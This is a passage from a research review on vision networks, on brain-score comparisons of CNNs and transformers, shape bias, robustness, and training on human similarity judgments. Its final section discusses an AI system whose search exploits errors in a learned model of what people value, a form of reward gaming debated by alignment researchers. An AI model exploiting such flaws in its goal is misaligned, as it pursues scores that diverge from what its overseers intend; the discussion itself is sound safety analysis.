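Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, avoided fitted weights by comparing which images the brain and each network treated as similar. The results were still much the same for 14 CNNs, whatever their architecture or training, and none fully captured how higher visual areas represent objects. Flexible fitting is therefore not the only reason that different CNNs give similar results, though this comparison did not include transformers.

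### Whether brain scores can identify an architecture

Near-equal scores could mean that architecture hardly matters, or that the scores are not sensitive to its effects. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, first confirmed that very different networks scored similarly, with standard deviations of only 0.016 to 0.023 for the monkey visual areas V2, V4 and IT. The exception was V1, where VOneNets, which have a built-in model of V1, scored significantly better.

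The researchers then replaced the brain with a network whose architecture they knew. They recorded 3,000 units from each layer of a target network, such as a ResNet-18, and tried to predict them from six candidates: three CNNs, the recurrent CORnet-S, a ViT and an MLP-Mixer. One candidate had the same architecture as the target and usually differed only in its random starting weights. If the method works, that candidate should predict the target best.

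The right architecture usually scored highest, but for several layers of the CNNs and CORnet-S, a different one did. CORnet-S best predicted some layers of ResNet-18, so a researcher who did not know the target's architecture would have concluded that it was recurrent. In other layers, the right architecture's lead was not statistically significant. Centred kernel alignment, which involves no fitted weights, always ranked the right architecture first, though sometimes narrowly.

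These were ideal conditions: there was no noise, and the correct answer was among the candidates. Neither is true of real brain recordings. The experiment weakens the conclusion that architecture is unimportant and, equally, any claim that a slightly higher score shows that the brain works like a CNN or a transformer.

There is also evidence that trained networks converge. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared networks with different designs, tasks and training data to find which dimensions of variation between images they shared. The shared dimensions matched human brain scans best. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of them hardly lowered its similarity to the brain. If brain scores depend mostly on features that nearly every network learns, they will reveal little about the features that set one architecture apart.

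### Untrained convolutional networks

The strongest evidence for the role of architecture comes from untrained networks. *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner, 2025) compared dozens of variants of convolutional networks, transformers and fully connected networks with recordings from monkeys and people. The networks had random weights, which removed any effect of training images or objective. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, convolutional networks with particular changes in dimensionality predicted visual cortex activity nearly as well as classic pretrained models, while untrained transformers did not.

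A plausible explanation is that even random filters respond to local patterns and preserve their position. A wide layer contains many such filters, and the regression can give the useful ones more weight. But the regression is fitted to brain recordings, so the complete predictor is partly trained even with a random network.

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* offers a check on this because it compares patterns of similarity without fitting such weights. The 2026 study found that an untrained CNN matched human V1 better than the same network after ordinary training. The correlation was only 0.053, but the untrained network stayed ahead in all five repetitions when the researchers corrected for a difference in how its layers scaled their inputs. In IT, a later visual area, the comparison could not distinguish untrained networks from trained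 ones.

Random weights may be less useful for later visual areas. According to a chapter title in Farahat's doctoral thesis (2025), sufficiently complex random-weight CNNs predict early visual cortex well, but not late visual cortex. By contrast, *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used a search to find random-weight CNNs that matched the brain better than pretrained classifiers. However, the search selected designs for their match with the brain, so brain data shaped these networks even though their weights stayed random.

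### How the effect of architecture changes with training

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 networks, including ResNets, EfficientNets, ConvNeXts, ViTs and CORnet-S, and followed them from random weights to full training. They trained them mostly on ImageNet, ecoset or subsets with as few as one image per category. They scored each network against recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and against the mistakes primates make when recognizing objects.

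ResNets and EfficientNets already had fairly high brain scores before training. ViTs and ConvNeXts started lower and needed much more data before their scores began to rise. CORnet-S did especially well with little data. With enough training, all the families reached similar scores.

Convolution alone doesn't seem to explain this early advantage, which fades with training, because ConvNeXt is a CNN too and also starts slowly. Gokce and Schrimpf group it with the ViTs as having a weaker inductive bias than a ResNet. Its wide filters and patch-cutting first layer may slow its start. The ConvNeXts and ViTs also used their designers' own training recipes, while the other networks shared a simpler one.

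A small ViT needed far more training steps to reach a given score when trained with labels than with SimCLR or DINO, whereas ResNet-50 improved at much the same rate with all three. The choice of objective therefore seems to matter more when an architecture has a weak built-in bias.

Gokce and Schrimpf summarized the effect of computation, C, with two curves:

brain score = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

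behaviour score = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

Here C is in units of 10 trillion operations. The brain score levels off at 0.48, while the behaviour score can in principle approach a perfect 1. But because the exponent is only 0.06, halving the remaining gap in behaviour would take about 100,000 times as much computation, so the curve does not imply that larger networks will soon behave like people. The formula may also fail far outside the range the researchers tested.

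Adding training data improved the scores more than adding weights did. The researchers estimate that, with ten times as much computation, the best average score would come from using about five times as many training samples and only twice as many weights. The kind of image also mattered, since training on handwritten digits hardly improved the scores.

The behaviour score rose closely with network accuracy, whereas odd-one-out accuracy hardly rose with it. The behaviour score compares networks with people on which objects they confuse in a recognition task, while the odd-one-out test compares them on how similar they judge unrelated objects to be.

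### Size, training length and images in one family

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, kept the network type and the objective fixed. They trained eight versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised ViT, varying their size, training images and training time. They compared the networks with brain scans from eight people and with magnetic recordings from four others, which track brain activity over time.

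Training had the largest effect. The biggest network's average encoding score rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it, and the score reached half of its final value within about the first 2% of training. Size had a small but consistent effect. Increasing the number of weights from 21 million to 1.1 billion raised the final score from 0.096 to 0.107.

To test the effect of training images, Raugel and colleagues trained three networks of the same size on 10 million images each. One set showed everyday scenes, another satellite views and the third cells under a microscope. All three networks became more like the brain, but the one trained on everyday scenes matched it best in nearly every region. Since all three had the same architecture and objective, this is clean evidence that the training images affect how closely a network resembles the brain.

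During training, the network came to predict early visual areas quickly and the prefrontal cortex much later. Before training, its layers matched brain responses in the wrong order, with the deepest layers best at predicting early responses. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (Cichy, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) likewise found that a network needed training on real-world categories before its stages lined up with those of the brain. Architecture may provide useful early features, but it does not seem to produce this alignment. Raugel and colleagues tested no CNNs, so their results do not show whether a CNN would need less training.

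### Does architecture matter less as data grows?

These experiments suggest that architecture matters most when a model has had little or no training, and matters less as the training data grows. Gokce and Schrimpf provide the most direct evidence, and the near-equal scores of the CLIP ResNets and ViTs are consistent with this. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes* reports a similar pattern for people's judgments of shapes. ViTs initially seemed closer to people than CNNs did, but the difference disappeared when the researchers considered only recent architectures. They note that many older CNNs benefit less from very large datasets.

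*Do Vision Model See Like the Brain* (2026), which compares networks with electrical activity recorded from the scalp, does not fit so well with these results. It found that CNNs and transformers matched brain activity about equally well in their early layers, but that transformers matched it better in the deeper ones. The transformers' lead depended on keeping the vectors for all patches, and the researchers suspect that CNNs lose information as they compress an image into a category. The way a network produces its answer could therefore explain the difference just as well as attention could.

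Shape bias is a more serious exception to the pattern that architecture matters less as training data grows. In Vishniakov and colleagues' tests, the largest ConvNeXt scored 8.5 points above the largest ViT after both had trained on two billion captioned images. Architecture's influence may fade only for brain scores and judged similarity, or those measures may be too coarse to detect the remaining differences between well-trained networks.

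A better test would be to train a CNN and a ViT of equal size on the same images, with datasets ranging from a few thousand images to billions, and to tune the training recipe equally well for each. Measuring shape bias, errors and judged similarity at each dataset size would show whether the gap closes on all of them. Gokce and Schrimpf came closest, but they used different recipes and measured mainly brain responses.

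In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) argue that researchers should concentrate on data and learning algorithms. They were replying to Bowers and colleagues, who had attributed the differences between neural networks' strategies and those of humans to limits of the networks' architecture. Linsley and Serre point to the neural harmonizer, which made existing networks rely on parts of an image closer to those humans use, without changing the networks' design. They accept that mechanisms borrowed from the brain can help, but they think the main problem is that networks are trained on the wrong data with the wrong objectives.

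Much of the later evidence supports them. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* concludes from a review of earlier work that data and objective often matter more than architecture or size once other factors are controlled. In the 2021 regression on error consistency, dataset size also had a stronger effect than architecture. But the harmonizer shows only that a new objective can be enough to change one kind of human-likeness, and does not rule out that a different architecture could have achieved the same with less data.

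Linsley and Serre propose training networks on moving, three-dimensional scenes, perhaps combined with touch and language, rather than simply on more photographs. They also propose objectives such as predicting what comes next. They admit that training on first-person video had brought little benefit so far, possibly because the datasets were too small. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, brain scores levelled off despite larger networks and more images of the usual kind, which is a reason to try such changes. It is an equally good reason to try new architectures, because every family they tested reached the same limit.

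## Whether human-like features make systems more robust or better aligned

The case for human-like features as a route to AI alignment is that a network that relies on the same features as people should handle new situations in ways people can predict. Its failures should then surprise people less often, which should make the network easier to direct towards what its users intend.

Vision researchers have mostly tested whether networks with more human-like features are more robust, meaning they stay accurate on unusual or damaged images. A robust network can still be unpredictable, because it may fail rarely but in places nobody expects. Error consistency comes closer to measuring predictability. Experiments with image classifiers do not test what goal a system pursues, so the further claim that more predictable systems also pursue the intended goal still rests on argument.

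### Shape bias without robustness

Training on repainted photographs made ResNet-50 more shape-biased and better at recognizing pictures damaged by noise or blur. Repainting also makes the training pictures more varied, which could improve robustness by itself, although many researchers assumed that the shape bias caused the improvement.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two explanations by raising shape bias without repainting images. They used an edge-detecting network to turn photographs from 20 ImageNet categories into black-and-white contour maps. They then trained a ResNet-18, first on these maps and then on the maps and photographs together. In some versions, they also replaced the average and spread of each filter's responses to photographs with random values, which disrupts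 texture information.

The network trained only on photographs named the shape in 63 of 400 cue-conflict images. Training with repainted pictures raised this to 144, with edge maps to 155, and with edge maps and randomized responses to 193. But only the repainted pictures made the network considerably more robust. Edge maps did not consistently improve robustness.

In further experiments, edge maps repainted in the style of paintings produced the strongest shape bias. Blending those pictures with the original photographs produced the most robust networks, but with a much weaker shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that robustness came from the variety of styles and that shape bias was a by-product. Their results show that a higher shape bias does not guarantee robustness, though tests on one small network and 20 categories can't rule out that using shape sometimes helps.

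Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training, so architecture could not explain the differences between them. They measured each network's shape bias, its reliance on low and high frequencies, and the width of the frequency band it used. They then tested the networks on ordinary photographs, damaged or difficult photographs, and sketches and other artistic renderings, as well as against adversarial attacks.

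No single bias predicted success on all of these tests. Networks with a higher shape bias were consistently less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among networks without adversarial training, a higher shape bias correlated with better recognition only of sketches and artistic pictures, which lack the usual textures. Among adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias of about 50% did best on artistic pictures and adversarial attacks, and those with a stronger bias did worse.

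Some of the less human-like features seemed useful. Networks that could recognize a few pictures from high frequencies alone, which people can hardly do, tended to do better on everything except adversarial attacks. Networks that, like people, used a narrow frequency band tended to do better on ordinary and damaged photographs but were less resistant to adversarial attacks.

One network can also be more robust than another to attacks but less robust to other image damage. An adversarially trained network correctly classified 64.4% of images under attack, compared with 18.4% for the ordinary ResNet-50. On images with noise, blur and similar damage, it classified only 38.8% correctly, compared with 41.1% for the ResNet-50. These findings are correlations across existing networks, and Gavrikov and Keuper accept that a bias might still help in combination with others. Their results still count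 against using shape bias as a general target for making networks robust.

### Robustness in CNNs and transformers

Early comparisons usually found transformers more robust than CNNs, and researchers often credited self-attention. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, objected that some of these studies had used old CNNs or given the transformers more training data, and that another had trained both families with the same recipe, which made the transformer much worse. They compared strong networks, each trained with its usual recipe, first on ImageNet-21k and then on the standard ImageNet.

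The table gives accuracy in percent. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, toys and similar depictions of objects. In the last column, an answer counts as correct only if it names the shape.

| Network | Type | Weights | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketches | Cue-conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
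| BiT ResNet-50 | CNN | 25M | 74.0 | 11.0 | 39.9 | 27.3 | 31.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CNN | 88M | 85.5 | 52.6 | 62.5 | 48.6 | 30.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | CNN | 196M | 86.3 | 58.2 | 64.6 | 50.1 | 35.2 |
| ViT-Base | ViT | 86M | 78.0 | 24.2 | 43.2 | 18.2 | 30.8 |
| ViT-Large | ViT | 304M | 84.4 | 47.1 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 47.2 |
| Swin-Base | hybrid | 87M | 84.7 | 49.7 | 59.6 | 45.1 | 27.0 |
| Swin-Large | hybrid | 195M | 85.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 48.9 | 30.1 |

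ConvNeXt-Large has fewer weights than ViT-Large but beat it on all three robustness tests, although ViT-Large classified far more of the cue-conflict images by shape. Self-attention is therefore not necessary for robustness, and the network that uses shape most is not always the most robust. ViT-Base's poor results are probably weak evidence about its architecture, because the ViT of nearly the same size in Vishniakov and colleagues' comparison reached 85.5% on ImageNet after training on the same two datasets.

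The researchers also tested whether attention protects a network from learning shortcuts. They joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half was enough to give the right answer. After training, they randomized one half at a time. Every network stayed above 95% accuracy when the photographs were random, but fell to between 48% and 53%, about chance, when the digits were. The CNNs, ViTs and hybrids had all learned to use the simple digit and ignore the vehicle.

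On ImageNet-R, 12 of the 13 networks, all except Swin-Large, tended to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. A user who relied on low confidence to warn of surprising failures would have been misled by both CNNs and ViTs.

### Training on human judgments of similarity

Human judgments might be a better training target than shape bias. The neural harmonizer uses human click maps as its target, and two other methods use odd-one-out choices, which reflect how people group objects.

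In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) started from the linear probe fitted to people's odd-one-out choices. The probe can damage other information in the features. For example, two breeds of dog might become hard to tell apart because people had only needed to distinguish dogs from furniture. With CLIP's ViT-Large, only 12.2% of images kept the same nearest neighbour after such an adjustment.

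Their gLocal transform therefore minimizes

L = (1 − α) L_human + α L_local + λ‖W − mI‖²

L_human measures disagreement with the human choices, and L_local penalizes changes in which images lie close together. The last term keeps W near a multiple of the identity matrix I, which would leave the similarities unchanged. The constants α and λ balance the terms, and m is the average of W's diagonal. With gLocal, 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbour.

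The researchers tested the new features on two tasks. For few-shot learning, they trained a simple classifier with only five labelled examples per category. For anomaly detection, they used the features to identify images that do not belong to a given category, where guessing scores 50%. The table shows averages over several datasets.

| Network | Features | Odd-one-out accuracy | Few-shot accuracy | Anomaly detection |
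|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | original | 52.8% | 53.1% | 89.7% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | fitted to human choices only | 59.9% | 41.2% | 90.8% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | gLocal | 59.9% | 55.0% | 91.5% |
| CLIP ViT-Large | original | 46.7% | 67.7% | 90.2% |
| CLIP ViT-Large | fitted to human choices only | 60.1% | 47.6% | 92.8% |
| CLIP ViT-Large | gLocal | 60.1% | 69.9% | 95.2% |

The two adjustments made the similarities equally human-like, but one lowered the ViT's few-shot accuracy by 20 points and the other raised it by two. The method of adjustment therefore matters as much as how human-like the network becomes. The CNN and the ViT improved about equally at few-shot learning. Networks trained only on ImageNet improved much less, and did not improve at all at anomaly detection. The researchers suspect that these networks lack the concepts people use, in which case reweighting their features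 could not supply them.

AligNet changes the network itself. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) first adjusted SigLIP, a large image-text model, to match people's odd-one-out choices and how much they disagreed. They used this model, the teacher, to sort the ImageNet photographs into broad groups, then formed triplets with two pictures from one group and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher gave the probability that each pair was the most similar. The researchers then trained other networks, the students, to match those probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

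The student networks included ViTs that had originally been trained with labels, with captions or with neither. To test them, the researchers collected new choices from 473 people. The largest gains came on triplets from very different categories, where the original networks matched the most common human answer 36% to 57% of the time and the retrained ones 66% to 69%. A typical person matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. The original label-trained ViT placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After retraining, it placed them closer to other animals.

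After retraining, the networks were also more often uncertain about the triplets that people took longer to answer. On the broad comparisons, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and human response time rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. This is some of the most direct evidence for the predictability step, although it concerns similarity judgments rather than recognition errors.

With one labelled example per category, accuracy also rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. All the networks did better on ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 points, and on test images that showed different kinds of object from the training images, such as new breeds within a broad category.

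Some of these gains could come from the teacher's own knowledge, since SigLIP is a strong model even without human judgments. gLocal, which uses no teacher, also improved few-shot learning, so human judgments probably contributed. AligNet's main results are for ViTs and do not show whether CNNs would gain as much.

Making a model more human-like may not always help. In their survey, Muttenthaler and colleagues report that Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) found a U-shaped relationship between alignment with people and few-shot learning. Models that were highly aligned or highly misaligned with people learned from much less data than those in between. A slight increase in alignment could therefore make a model worse at first. Neither gLocal nor AligNet showed an overall loss, but before-and-after comparisons could easily miss a temporary one.

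### The cost of matching people

*LAION-C* shows that robustness can no longer be safely assumed to require more human-like vision. It once seemed to because people were much better than networks at recognizing distorted pictures. The benchmark uses six artificial distortions that are unlikely to appear even in web-scale training data. One rebuilds a picture from small photographs, another covers it with geometric shapes, and a third brightens and darkens alternate squares. Nineteen people classified the pictures in 11,400 trials.

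The best models roughly matched the best people on three distortions and clearly beat them on the other three. People still did better on the strongest version of one distortion, which breaks the picture into bent vertical lines. The models' errors still differed from people's. The researchers think the models combined many cues, probably including the background, and conclude that a better score on such tests now indicates less human-like vision.

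Any model more accurate than people must differ from them on some pictures, but not all of these differences reduce safety. Error consistency falls both when a model succeeds where people fail and when it fails where people succeed. Only the second kind of difference produces surprising failures. A more useful safety measure would be the share of pictures that people find easy but the model gets wrong, which can fall even as the model becomes less human-like overall.

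### From misread images to misread values

Adversarial examples, the slightly altered images used in adversarial training, cause the most striking failures of this kind. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, considers what such failures might mean for more powerful AI. Suppose developers train a network to judge whether an action is good, and another system searches for the actions the network scores highest. Even if the network is right about almost every ordinary action, a powerful search will reach unusual ones, including some that score well only because the network is wrong about them.

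On this view, strange errors on images matter because similar errors could appear in a system's learned idea of what people value. In 2018, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether better training could remove such errors. Yudkowsky expected networks to keep "weird squiggles" in what they learn, which a powerful intelligence could find and exploit. Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work given a large enough network and enough data.

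Davis sees some support for Christiano in an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. They adversarially trained image classifiers and searched for small image changes that still fooled the classifiers. These changes also altered what people reported seeing, whereas random changes of the same size had no effect. The changes measured 30 on a scale where two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. This is a more demanding kind of human-likeness than a high shape bias, because it holds up when someone is searching for differences. But the experiment covered only limited changes to images that people saw for less than a second.

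One reply to Davis is that adversarial training is hard to extend from images to values. Developers can assume that a tiny change to an image leaves its correct label the same. They have no comparable rule for which changes to a situation leave its moral value the same, and asking people about every case would be slow. People's judgments might also have adversarial examples, as the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues suggests for vision.

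Another reply is that excessive reliance on fine detail seems specific to CNNs and disappears with scale. The evidence is mixed. Shape bias tends to rise with network size, in CNNs as well as ViTs, but Gavrikov and Keuper found that a ResNet-50 trained with 100 million additional images had the same 21% shape bias as the ordinary version. Even if scale eliminated texture bias, the digit experiment shows that transformers can still rely on a simple shortcut.

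The most basic objection is that perception and goals are different things. Davis accepts that having the right concept is necessary but not sufficient for doing the right thing. A delivery robot could recognize pedestrians exactly as people do and still endanger them if its training rewarded only speed. Human-like features would help more if the robot's reward came from a network that scored camera images for signs of danger, since an error in that network would become an error in the goal. Even then, the developers would have to choose to reward safety, and they could not use any test of shape bias, error consistency or similarity to check whether they had.
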